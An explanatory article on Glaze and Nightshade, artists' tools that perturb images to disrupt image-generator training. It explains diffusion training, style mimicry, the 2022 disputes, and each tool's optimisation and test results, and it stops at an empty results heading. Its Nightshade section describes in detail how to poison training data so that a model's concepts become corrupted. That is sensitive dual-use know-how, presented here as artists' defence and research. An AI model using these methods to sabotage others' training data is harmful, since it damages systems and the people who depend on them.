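# Cloaked and Poisoned Artworks: Whether Artists' Tools Survive Retraining and Commercial Absorption

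## How image generators learn an artist's style

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that artists run on their pictures before posting them online. Both make small changes to the pixels that are hard for a person to spot and are meant to mislead any AI image generator that later trains on the picture. Glaze hides an artist's style from the generator. Nightshade damages what the generator has learned about a subject, such as dogs or hats. The SAND Lab, a computer security group at the University of Chicago, released Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in early 2024. By March 2025, people had downloaded Glaze more than 5 million times and Nightshade more than 2 million times, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). Whether the protection lasts is in dispute, and much of the dispute is about how a generator learns from a picture.

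### From picture to features

Stable Diffusion, the freely downloadable generator at the centre of the dispute, is a latent diffusion model, which means it works on a compressed representation of a picture instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design mainly to reduce the computing needed. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics card.

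Training uses pictures with captions, and every pair goes through the same steps:

1. A network called the encoder converts the picture into features, the numbers that the rest of the model works with. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a colour picture 512 pixels square (786,432 numbers) comes out as 16,384 numbers. Papers on protecting art usually call the encoder a feature extractor.
2. The training program adds random noise to the features, sometimes a faint grain and sometimes enough to bury them.
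3. A second and much larger network, the denoiser, takes in the noisy features and outputs an estimate of the noise.
4. The caption guides that estimate. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, which feed into the denoiser at several of its layers.
5. The program compares the estimate with the noise it really added, and adjusts the denoiser slightly to shrink the error.

In symbols, training minimises

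$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy features, $t$ the noise level, $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoiser's estimate. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many pictures and many draws of noise.

The model learns style only indirectly through this procedure. When a picture is captioned "castle at dusk, by Greg Rutkowski", the denoiser can estimate the noise well only if its weights reflect the typical features of such pictures. After enough of them, the name alone can steer the estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little at a time guided by the user's prompt, and passes the result through a decoder, which turns features back into pixels.

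Newer generators have changed the third step. According to *CLaW* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX learn the direction from the noise to the picture's features, rather than the noise itself. In both the older and newer designs, the denoiser receives only the encoder's output, not the picture, so anything that distorts that output distorts what the model learns. Rombach and colleagues considered it an advantage that a lab can train the encoder once and reuse it for many models. This reuse also helps artists, because a program can compute its changes to a picture against one public encoder that many generators share.

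### Collection and fine-tuning

Training a general image generator, called a base model, takes an enormous number of pictures, which companies and research groups collect from the web. Stable Diffusion's came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned image links that a German nonprofit compiled. Nobody had to single out any artist. Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, had many works on the portfolio site ArtStation and had added English descriptions, which help blind readers and search engines. Those descriptions also made the pictures easy to scrape and gave the model captions to learn from, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022).

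*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a base model needs between 112 and 241 pictures in a style before it can imitate it, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion and on whether the styles are classical or modern. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model repeatedly with more and more of one artist's work, at an estimated cost of $10 million. Verma and colleagues instead took two sets of 400 art styles that already appeared in the training data in very different quantities, generated 1,000 pictures for each style, scored how closely these resembled the originals, and looked for the count at which the scores jumped. One art expert, judging 20 of the styles, agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. The threshold is rough, because the method assumes that every picture teaches the model equally, which Verma and colleagues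 themselves doubt, and because counting by name can miss many pictures. Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have 19 pictures in the data, but another 15,850 had captions with just "Mossa". Still, the threshold implies that a base model can copy famous and prolific artists by name, and that many working illustrators fall below the threshold.

For those illustrators the threat is fine-tuning, which means training a base model further on a few chosen pictures. In the best-known method, *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) took three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, and captioned each with a rare string of letters followed by the word "dog". About 1,000 training steps, which took about five minutes on a data-centre graphics card, taught the model to associate the string with that dog. Training on so few pictures can make every dog the model draws look more like the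 one in the photographs, so the method also trains on generic dog images that the model generated beforehand, to preserve its ability to draw other dogs.

When an artist's portfolio replaces the pictures of the dog, the new word stands for a style. In *Glaze*, the paper that introduced the program, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) use the term style mimicry for generating pictures in an artist's style without consent. They report that a forger needs as few as 20 pictures and an average of 18.3 minutes on a GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016.

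A forger's training set of 20 pictures consists almost entirely of one person's work, so an artist who alters every picture before posting it can in principle alter the whole set. But the forger can also look at each picture and clean it up. A trainer handling billions of images has no time for that, but one artist's portfolio is a tiny share of the data, and only many altered pictures of the same subject could have any effect. Glaze is chiefly a defence against the forger, and Nightshade is aimed at the trainer.

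### Small changes and large shifts

Both programs need a perturbation, a small computed change to the pixels that a person barely notices but that moves the picture a long way in feature space. A picture's features are its coordinates in this space, which Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* compares to a map where related things are close together.

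A simplified example shows how tiny pixel changes can greatly alter an encoder's output. Suppose one feature is the sum of an image's 786,432 pixel values, with half of them, scattered over the picture, counted as negative, and every value is changed by the same tiny amount. If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum moves by roughly the square root of 786,432, or about 890 times the tiny amount. If each change goes in the direction that raises the sum, the sum moves by 786,432 times that amount. That is nearly 900 times as far, although both altered pictures differ from the original by equally little at every pixel. A real encoder is far from a simple sum and the real ratio will be different, but the principle is the same. Anyone with a copy of the encoder can calculate which way to change each pixel, and the resulting changes look to a person like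 faint texture.

Some encoders are easier to attack than others. Stable Diffusion uses a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which compresses an image so that a decoder can rebuild it. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) traces the weakness of such networks to a lack of noise in the encoding. Noise during training forces an encoder to place similar pictures at similar coordinates, but an encoder that works almost without noise need not do so. Rombach and colleagues applied only a slight penalty to smooth the VAE's features because they wanted faithful reconstructions, so its fragility seems to result from preserving fine detail. The denoiser is harder to attack. In the small-scale experiments of *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), attacks that could not work through the encoder lost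 much of their effect.

Image generators are harder to disrupt with small changes than face recognisers are. Shan and colleagues tried two existing programs that protect photographs from face recognition, and both did poorly against image generators even with highly visible changes. A face recogniser keeps only the features that distinguish one person from another, so a small change to a photograph can change the identity it outputs. A generator's encoder has to keep nearly everything, including objects, positions and colours, and a perturbation spread across all of these is too weak to shift any of them far. Glaze avoids this problem by concentrating its changes on the features that carry style.

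The perturbation budget limits how visible the changes may be. If $\delta$ is the perturbation and $p$ the budget, the program must keep $|\delta| < p$. A larger $p$ allows stronger protection but makes the picture look worse. A pixel-by-pixel difference is a poor way to measure $|\delta|$ because it doesn't match what people notice. For example, blurring a photograph changes its pixel values little but its appearance a great deal. Glaze instead uses LPIPS, a score introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). To compute it, a program feeds both images to an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are, using weights fitted to human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of these judgments, mostly by showing people a small patch of an image and two distorted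 copies and asking which copy was closer to the original.

People spent about three seconds on each choice, and the patches were 64 pixels square. An illustrator looking at a finished painting is a much stricter judge. Mignon Zakuga, who paints book covers and uses both Glaze and Nightshade, told Scientific American that the changes are sometimes noticeable and called them a "necessary sacrifice". In its main tests, Glaze limited its changes to an LPIPS score of 0.05.

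### The quarrel of 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in late August 2022, within days of Google's announcement of DreamBooth. Google kept its code private, citing the risk of misuse. Eleven days later an Amazon engineer published a free version that worked with Stable Diffusion.

Rutkowski felt the effects of the base model first. By mid-September his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that indexes Stable Diffusion images, compared with about 2,000 or fewer each for Picasso and Michelangelo. When he searched for his work online, he found pictures that carried his name but that he had not made. That autumn he and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. A user then built a generator specifically for Rutkowski's style, as the journalist Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. Removing an artist's work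 from a base model does not stop someone with copies of the pictures and a graphics card from training a model on them.

Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to copy the style of Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator. The technology writer Andy Baio interviewed both of them for *Invasive Diffusion* (Baio, 2022). Kalu trained the model on 32 of Mengert's illustrations in about two and a half hours, using less than $2 of rented computing, and posted it under her name for anyone to use. He had not known her work before and was helping another user who was struggling to copy it. Mengert called the experience invasive. She said she would have refused permission, and that she could not have given it for many of the pictures because clients such as Disney owned them. She also thought the imitation was shallow, good at brush texture and colour but poor at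 the characters she considered the point of her work. Kalu took her name off the model after Baio passed on her reaction. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

In December, artists' anger spread to ArtStation, where generated images had begun to appear on the front page. Thousands of users posted the same picture, a red "no" sign over the letters "AI", until it filled the site's trending page, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). ArtStation replied that it did not want to be "a gatekeeper" whose terms stifled AI research. It offered a tag artists could use to forbid training on their work but would not apply it by default, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*.

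By then the Chicago researchers were already involved. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian illustrator, had written to ask whether Fawkes, the lab's program for cloaking photographs against face recognition, could also protect paintings. It could not, but she told the lab about an upcoming online town hall held by the Concept Art Association, an artists' group. Chicago magazine dates this first contact to June 2022. Shan and colleagues date it to September, which fits better, because Rutkowski spoke at the meeting about the misuse of his name in prompts. Ben Zhao, who leads the lab with Heather Zheng, was first in line to ask questions. He suggested software that would track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could be paid, or a tool that would turn scraped art into digital junk. The host, the illustrator Karla Ortiz, preferred the more mischievous idea that if anyone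 typed her name into a generator, "bananas would come out". Ortiz and two other artists sued several AI companies in January 2023, and the lab released Glaze that March.

The tools' makers argue that protected images make it slower and more expensive to take art without consent, perhaps expensive enough that companies would rather pay for a licence. Many security researchers reply that artists have to publish first, so whoever trains later can study the protection and find a way round it. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Scientific American that these "are not future-proof tools". Some sociologists argue that businesses tend to absorb opposition by taking in its people, symbols and some of its demands without changing their own aims. This could happen to the artists' resistance even if the cloaks kept working.

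## The case for cloaking: Glaze

Most independent illustrators live on commissions, and clients find them through the samples they post online. A forger can train a model on the same samples to copy their style, but artists who take their work down to avoid this lose clients. The SAND Lab built Glaze so that artists could keep posting their work in a form that teaches a model the wrong style.

### Why artists cannot just stop posting

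In January 2023, two months before Glaze came out, the lab surveyed 1,207 people in the art world. Shan and colleagues reported the results in the paper that introduced the program. Some 46% worked full-time as artists, 50% worked part-time or freelance, and 4% were not artists but felt involved. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those who did, 53% had already started posting less or removing work, or expected to, and 55% thought a smaller online presence would significantly affect their careers. Among all the artists, 24% said AI art had already affected their job security, and another 53% expected it to within three years.

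These figures probably overstate the alarm among illustrators. A handful of professional artists passed the survey round their own groups, and those who were already worried had the most reason to reply. This bias does little to weaken the makers' argument, since worried artists are the ones who would use a cloak. Their main complaint was that companies took existing pictures without permission or payment, which was a major concern for most of them. This complaint is narrower than a dislike of AI art, and one respondent would have had "no problem" with the generators if companies had asked first and paid.

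Artists already had some crude defences. More than 80% had watermarked their pictures or posted them at low resolution, and some had started taking pictures down. These measures hurt artists' careers because artists get jobs through the work they post, according to UChicago CS News' *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*.

Other remedies need somebody else's help. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, a doctoral dissertation from the same lab, went through them and found each one wanting:

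- **Opt-outs.** A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask scrapers to stay away, but many scrapers ignore it, and the request does not cover copies of the picture on other sites. An artist can also attach a notice to the image file, but most platforms strip such notices out.
- **Differential privacy.** A trainer can add noise during training so that nobody can single out one person's data. Companies have little reason to accept the weaker model that results, and the noise would not stop a model from learning a style.
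- **Law.** Lawsuits and regulation could change how companies behave in the long run. But they take years and mostly stop at national borders, and it is hard to prove that a company used a particular picture when outsiders cannot see inside its model.

A cloak needs no cooperation from platforms, companies or courts, because the artist applies it before posting. On its Glaze page, the University of Chicago lab calls the program a necessary first step and warns that it is not a permanent solution, but hopes it will protect artists until legal and regulatory efforts take hold. The lab gives Glaze away, says it has no plans to profit from it, and keeps the source code private to make the program harder to study and defeat. In the announcement of a September 2026 IEEE talk, *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, Zhao still described the lab's purpose as protecting the people most vulnerable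 to harm from generative AI.

The case for Glaze depends on the claim that a single change to a picture can be faint enough for an artist to accept but strong enough to mislead a model.

### Why face cloaks failed on paintings

Fawkes, the lab's program for face photographs, shifts a face's features towards those of a different person. To test whether the same method could protect art, Shan and colleagues replaced its face-recognition network with an image generator's feature extractor and limited the visible change with LPIPS, as Glaze does. The adapted program pushed each painting's features towards those of a randomly chosen painting by another artist. Only 41.0% of the artists who judged the results called the protection a success. LowKey and PhotoGuard did worse. LowKey, another face cloak, pushes a picture's features away from their original values without a specific target. PhotoGuard,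 which is meant to stop people from editing photographs with AI, shrinks the features towards zero.

A random painting differs from the artist's in nearly everything that a generator's features record. If the artist has painted a castle at dusk and the program picks a portrait as the target, most of the distance between the two sets of features comes from the subject, layout and colours. The program then uses most of its perturbation budget to make the castle register as a face, which leaves little for the brushwork. Changing the subject doesn't help the artist, because a base model can already draw castles and she only needs it to fail at drawing them in her style.

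Nobody knows how to identify the features that carry style, so a tool cannot change only those. Artists and critics have no mathematical definition of style, and the features that mark one style may be irrelevant to another. Shan and colleagues suggest that impressionism depends more on colour and cubism more on shape.

Glaze gets round this by comparing the picture with a copy in another style. Image generators can make such a copy through style transfer, which leaves the subject and layout mostly alone. If Glaze redraws the castle as a cubist painting, the castle stays where it was, so most of the difference between the two sets of features must be a difference of style. A perturbation that moves the original towards the cubist copy therefore uses most of its allowed change on style, and Glaze never has to identify the style features.

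### Computing a cloak

Glaze starts with the artist's pictures and a perturbation budget $p$, and works in three steps.

1. **Choose a target style.** For each candidate style, the program takes a few example pictures and averages their features, which gives the style's typical position in feature space. It does the same for the artist's own pictures and measures how far every candidate lies from the artist. It then picks at random from the styles between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. In the 2023 tests there were 1,119 candidates, so about 280 qualified.
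2. **Make a style-transferred copy.** Stable Diffusion redraws each picture in the target style.
3. **Compute the perturbation.** The program searches for a small change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to those of the copy.

A target style too close to the artist's own would not protect the artist. Fauvism and impressionism look alike to an untrained eye, so a forger whose model had learned Fauvism from an impressionist's pictures might still get a passable imitation. Distance presumably has an upper limit because a faint perturbation can move a picture only a little way towards a very distant style. Shan and colleagues advise artists to use the same target for all their work, so that every picture pulls the model in the same direction.

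The third step solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<p$$

- $x$ is the original picture and $\delta$ is the perturbation, or cloak, so $x+\delta$ is the picture that the artist posts.
- $T$ is the target style and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy of $x$ in that style.
- $\Phi$ is the feature extractor.
- $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the distance between two sets of features.
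- $|\delta|$ is how visible the change is to a person, and $p$ is the budget.

Searching under a strict limit is awkward, so Glaze replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises

$$\lVert\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\ 0)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the copy and those of the cloaked picture. $\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)$ is the LPIPS score between the original and the cloaked picture. While that score stays below $p$, the second term is zero and only the first affects the search. Once the score passes $p$, the second term grows, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how steeply. In the 2023 version, the search took 500 small steps, each adjusting the pixels in the direction that lowered the total. This took 1.2 minutes per picture on a Titan RTX, a high-end graphics card, and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary Intel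 processor.

Cloaked pictures look normal to a forger who downloads them, and they are easy to caption. In the lab's tests, an automatic captioning program still described them correctly because their subjects had barely moved in feature space. The forger then trains a model on captions such as "mountain range" followed by the artist's name, paired with the features of a mountain range in a somewhat different style, and the model attaches the artist's name to that style. Zhao likes to use Karla Ortiz, whose paintings are realistic and high in contrast, as an example. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, a model trained on her cloaked pictures produced an abstract swirl vaguely reminiscent of Van Gogh.

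With such a small budget, the features shift only part of the way to the target. Shan and colleagues give two reasons why that can be enough. First, a generator's output varies smoothly with what it has learned, so even a small error about the style shows up in the picture, usually as a blend of the artist's style and the target. A face recogniser, by contrast, has to choose one name from a list, so a weakened cloak often leaves its answer unchanged. Second, a forger needs a good imitation, and thick Van Gogh brushstrokes in the middle of a realist portrait spoil it. The argument is plausible, but smoothness also helps the forger, because removing part of a cloak should recover part of the style.

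### The 2023 tests

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by trying to imitate artists' work themselves. Four working artists each gave them between 26 and 34 private pictures, none of which appeared in the public training datasets. The team also took 30 pictures by each of 195 historical artists, such as Monet and Van Gogh, from WikiArt, an online collection. The historical artists were a harder test because the base models had already learned from some of their work.

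For each artist, the team captioned the pictures automatically, added the artist's name to every caption and fine-tuned a base model on 80% of the captioned pictures. They then prompted the model with the captions of the other 20% and compared its output with the real pictures. They did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the latest version when they began, and with DALL-E-mega, an open model that follows the design of OpenAI's first DALL-E.

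The team asked artists to judge the imitations because it thought only artists could say whether one had captured a style. Each rater saw four imitations next to four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". At least ten people rated each attempt. The percentages below are the share of raters who chose one of the top two ratings, not the share of imitations that failed. The third system in the table, Scenario.gg, is a commercial website that trains a model on pictures a customer uploads. The team did not know which model or method it used.

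| Model and artists | Rated protected, without cloaks | Rated protected, with cloaks |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL-E-mega, working artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL-E-mega, historical artists | 29.8% | 96.8% |
| Scenario.gg, working artists | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| Scenario.gg, historical artists | 7.2% | 92.1% |

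The middle column is a check on whether artists who dislike AI art would praise any tool against it. Hardly any raters called the protection a success when the forger trained on uncloaked pictures. The DALL-E-mega rows are less informative because that model drew so badly that almost a third of raters saw protection where there was none.

The ratings covered only 13 artists, the four working ones and nine of the historical ones. For all 199 artists, the team used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to pick the three most likely genres for each imitation from a list of 40. They counted the cloak as effective if the artist's real genre was not among the three. For working artists on Stable Diffusion, the share of imitations that met this test rose from 2.4% without cloaks to 96.4% with them. This agrees with the human ratings, but genre is a coarse measure, because two impressionists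 can have quite different styles and CLIP would put both in the same genre.

A forger can generate many images and keep the best one, so the team generated 100 imitations from the same prompt and used CLIP to check whether any belonged to the right genre. At least one did in only 4.3% of cases, and most artists still judged those few to be failed imitations.

They also varied the feature extractor, since an artist cannot know which one a forger will use. When the artist and forger used the same extractor, 93.5% of raters judged the protection successful. The figure was 91.3% when the forger's extractor had a different design, and 90.2% when it had also been trained on different data.

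For artists with long careers, the most important result is the one for partial cloaking, because much of their work is already online without protection. The rating was 91.5% when three quarters of the forger's pictures were cloaked, 90.1% when half were, and 87.2% when only a quarter were. Many artists could reach a quarter fairly soon. Among those with work already online, more than 40% expected their output to grow by at least a quarter of that amount each year. If they cloaked the new work, about a fifth of their pictures would be protected after 12 months.

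However, the 87.2% figure assumes that the forger trains on everything. A forger can avoid the cloaks by leaving out whatever was posted after March 2023. Shan and colleagues concede that a forger can copy established artists from their older work alone. They add that more than 81% of the artists they surveyed had changed their style, and that half of those worried less about the theft of an old one. This is more reassuring for a young illustrator who is still developing than for someone whose style settled a decade ago. By 2025 Shan was describing Glaze as a tool that assumes most or all of the forger's pictures are protected, which is more cautious than the 2023 result suggests.

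The team chose the budget of 0.05 by asking 1,156 artists whether they would post a cloaked picture on their own websites in place of the original. At that level, more than 92% were willing. At 0.2, where anyone can see the change, 32.8% still were, which surprised the researchers. One artist wrote of being ready to "sacrifice a bit image quality for protection". Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the protection rating only from 93.3% to 96.1%. Those ratings were measured against a forger who does nothing about the cloak, though, and a stronger cloak may help more against one who does. The lab also tried several countermeasures, such as adding noise to the pictures, and reported protection above 85% against each.

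The evaluation favors Glaze because raters could call the protection successful if the imitation was in the wrong style or if it was simply bad. Yet the lab's website lists low-quality copies among the harms of style mimicry, because they dilute an artist's reputation. Poor results may well lead forgers to give up, which would protect the artist, but the tests did not measure whether they do.

The second concerns famous styles. The table shows strong protection for historical artists, but the University of Chicago warns on its page that Glaze works poorly or not at all for styles that base models already know, such as Van Gogh's. The results probably differ because the forger in the tests always fine-tuned on cloaked pictures, which trained the model away from what it knew. A real forger who wants a Van Gogh or a Rutkowski can skip the fine-tuning and type the artist's name. Glaze is most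 useful to the many illustrators whom base models cannot yet imitate by name.

### Cloaks that attack the denoiser

Glaze attacks only the encoder, since its formula contains only the features from $\Phi$. Two other free tools from 2023 can attack the denoiser. Anti-DreamBooth, by Thanh Van Le and colleagues at the Vietnamese company VinAI, protects photographs of people by searching for a perturbation that makes the denoiser's training error as large as possible. Because the forger's denoiser changes as it trains, the program keeps fine-tuning a stand-in copy of the model and updates the perturbation to match. Mist, by Chumeng Liang and Xiaoyu Wu, protects artworks and can attack both networks. One part of its objective pulls the encoder's features towards those of a fixed, busy pattern, which then tends to show up in the forger's output, and the other part raises the denoiser's error. Mist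 uses the same pattern for everyone, while Glaze picks a new target style for each artist.

### Uptake

Glaze was well received by security researchers and artists. Shan and colleagues won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2023 USENIX Security conference, one of the main meetings in computer security, and shared that year's Internet Defense Prize. The first cloaked painting released publicly was Ortiz's *Musa Victoriosa*. Downloads passed 740,000 by June 2023 and a million by July, according to Shan (2023). VentureBeat reported more than 2.3 million by March 2024, and Zhao later told University of Chicago Magazine that the count was almost seven million.

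Download counts don't measure how many artists use Glaze, since people download the program again when a new version comes out. No one knows how many cloaked pictures are online either. Glaze runs on the artist's own computer and sends no art back to the lab, which reassures artists but means the lab can't count the pictures.

Glaze needs a computer, but many artists work mainly on phones and tablets, and few own a powerful graphics card. In August 2023 the lab opened WebGlaze, a free website that cloaks pictures on rented servers paid for by the lab's research grants. It is open by invitation to any human artist who does not use generative AI.

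Glaze has also changed since the tests. Version 2.0 made cloaks less visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, where they had shown up most. In version 2.1, the University of Chicago team altered the algorithm again to resist a newly published attack. The current Windows version, 2.2, adds support for Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards.

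## The case for poisoning: Nightshade

Glaze doesn't stop companies from collecting billions of pictures to train base models. The SAND Lab doesn't expect Nightshade to stop this either, but it wants any company that trains on pictures without permission to risk damaging its model.

### The argument for deterrence

Before Nightshade, an artist who wanted to stay out of a base model depended on opt-outs. Large companies have promised to respect robots.txt, but small ones have no incentive to. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) add in *Nightshade*, the paper that introduced the program, that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a company has kept its promise. In the 2025 dissertation, Shan also objects that opting out leaves all the work to the artist. Few artists do it because the system is confusing and hard to use, so Shan argues that not opting out does not amount to consent.

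Zhao's alternative is "to raise the price for unauthorized training on scraped data", as he said in Marketplace's *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping* (2024). He has also compared the program to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. In its release statement, quoted by MediaNama (2024), the lab wrote that it wanted to make unlicensed data expensive enough that licensing "becomes a viable alternative", not to break models.

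The threat depends on a poisoned model being hard to repair. Shan and colleagues argue that removing the influence of particular pictures from a trained model is impractical at this scale, so a trainer who discovers the damage can do little except go back to an older version. Training the first Stable Diffusion from scratch took about 150,000 hours of graphics-card time and cost about $600,000, so trainers usually update an existing model with newly collected pictures instead. Every update is another chance to take in poison. Pictures collected before the artist poisoned them stay clean, so the threat applies only to future collecting.

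A trainer could instead look for the poisoned images and remove them. "In some sense, we also win in those cases," Shan said in an interview with Keegan, in *Meet Nightshade*, because the artists' pictures are then left out of training, as they wanted. This seems to conflict with the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, which advises artists not to label their pictures as poisoned, since trainers would find and remove them and the poison would fail. The two positions serve different aims. An artist who only wants to stay out of the training data should welcome a filter, and a visible label would be the easiest way to trigger one, but poisoning deters trainers only while they can't tell which pictures are safe.

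By 2025 Shan had conceded that the lab's tools "are not foolproof" and that a sophisticated opponent can get around them. The dissertation defends them partly with an argument from the internet researcher David Clark, who wrote in 2002 that the parties to any large technical system will always struggle over its design, and that designers should leave room for the struggle. On this view, Nightshade is worth having if it gives artists something to bargain with. Whether companies have begun to pay is a separate question, but they have no reason to fear Nightshade unless a modest number of pictures can damage a model trained on billions.

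### Concept sparsity

When Nightshade appeared, the usual view was that image generators could not be poisoned in practice. In earlier research on image classifiers, attackers had to poison more than 5% of the training data to plant a hidden trigger, and about 20% to make the classifier worse in general. One attack on an image generator had poisoned half of the data. Even 1% of a base model's training data is millions of pictures.

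Shan and colleagues reply that these percentages are calculated from the wrong total. Someone who wants to spoil the word "dog" only has to outweigh the pictures that teach the model about dogs, not the whole dataset. They use the term "concept sparsity" for the scarcity of pictures about any one concept, and they measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million captioned pictures. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept and counted how many pictures went with each. For more than 92% of the nouns, the share was below 0.04%, or 240,000 pictures. "Dog" had about 0.1%, or 600,000.

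Counting by word understates the clean data, because a model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy". Shan and colleagues therefore made a second count that included pictures for closely related words, using a text encoder to measure how close two words are in meaning. More than 92% of concepts still had less than 0.2% of the pictures, but that could now mean just under 1.2 million pictures each, and some concepts' shares rose sharply. "Portrait" went from 0.17% to 3.28%, or nearly 20 million pictures. In the team's tests, the second count better predicted how hard a concept was to poison.

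The paper's abstract gives the number of pictures for a typical concept as "on the order of thousands". That may be right for obscure nouns, but it is too low for words people often type into generators. The paper lists ten words common in prompts on Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, and even the rarest, "alien", has about 52,000 pictures.

### Mislabelling

The simplest way to exploit concept sparsity needs no special software. To attack "dog", you choose an unrelated concept, such as "cat", and gather captions that mention dogs but not cats, and photographs that show cats but no dogs. You then post the cat photographs with the dog captions as their alt text, the description that a web page attaches to a picture. A model that trains on enough of these pairs will draw a cat when a user asks for a dog.

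Shan and colleagues tried this on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures, which took eight days per run on a data-centre graphics card. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were existing models that they updated with 100,000 new pictures (50,000 according to an appendix). They attacked 121 concepts, including 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles.

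The model trained from scratch saw an average of 2,260 clean pictures for each concept, including related ones. With 500 mislabelled pictures added, human raters judged 82% of its output for the attacked concept to be wrong, and with 1,000, 98%. The existing models needed 750 mislabelled pictures to reach 85%, and 1,000 to pass 90%. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style covers the whole picture and an object only part of it.

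This attack would be of little use to artists. It requires posting a picture of a cat labelled "dog", when the artist wants to post her painting of a dog with an accurate description. Shan and colleagues expected false alt text to do ordinary visitors little harm because browsers show it only when a picture fails to load, but screen readers read it aloud to blind people. The attack is also easy to detect. Trainers commonly use software to check that captions in scraped data match their pictures, and one such check caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones.

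### How Nightshade makes a poisoned image

Shifting a picture's features so that it looks like a dog to a person and a cat to a model is not enough to make the poison much more efficient. When Shan and colleagues did this with Glaze, they needed about 800 pictures, hardly fewer than with mislabelling.

The Nightshade paper traces the problem to how models learn from varied data. Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, background and caption, so each one adjusts the model in a slightly different direction and many of the adjustments cancel out. Poisoned images that all push the same way should therefore each have a much larger effect. Nightshade makes them in three steps. Suppose the aim is again to make a model produce cats when prompted for dogs.

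1. **Select captions.** The program starts with a large collection of real pictures of dogs and their captions. It uses a text encoder to measure how close each caption is to the word "dog", keeps the 5,000 closest, and draws as many as it needs at random. The random draw prevents a trainer from repeating the selection and finding the same pictures.
2. **Generate anchor images.** The program prompts an image generator for "a photo of cat" many times. The results, called anchor images, are typical cats as the generator understands them, and they resemble one another more than real photographs of cats would.
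3. **Perturb the real pictures.** Each selected caption belongs to a real picture of a dog. The program pairs this picture with one of the anchors and searches for a small perturbation that brings its features close to the anchor's.

The third step solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ D\big(F(x_t+\delta),\ F(x^a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert<p$$

Here $x_t$ is the real picture that goes with caption $t$, $x_t+\delta$ is the poisoned image, $x^a$ is the anchor, $F$ is the feature extractor and $D$ is the distance between two sets of features. The formula is otherwise the same as Glaze's in different notation, and Nightshade solves it in the same way. It took 94 seconds per picture on the high-end graphics card that the lab had used to test Glaze. The budget was 0.07, slightly looser than the 0.05 in Glaze's main tests. The main difference is that Glaze moves a picture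 towards a copy of itself in another style, while Nightshade moves it towards a picture of something else.

The finished image still shows a dog, and its caption still mentions a dog, so neither a person nor an ordinary caption check detects anything wrong. But the encoder converts the image into features that lean towards those of a cat, and the denoiser learns to connect the word "dog" with them. Shan and colleagues observed this kind of change in Stable Diffusion 2 by mapping which parts of a picture the model linked to a word. The map for "hat" picked out the shape of a hat before poisoning and a banana afterwards.

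The lab's face cloak had failed on paintings because a faint perturbation could not shift a picture's features all the way to those of an unrelated picture. Nightshade probably also shifts each poisoned image only part of the way, such as from a dog toward a cat. Using hundreds of poisoned images may make up for this, because they all push the model in the same direction while the clean images push it in many.

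### What the tests found

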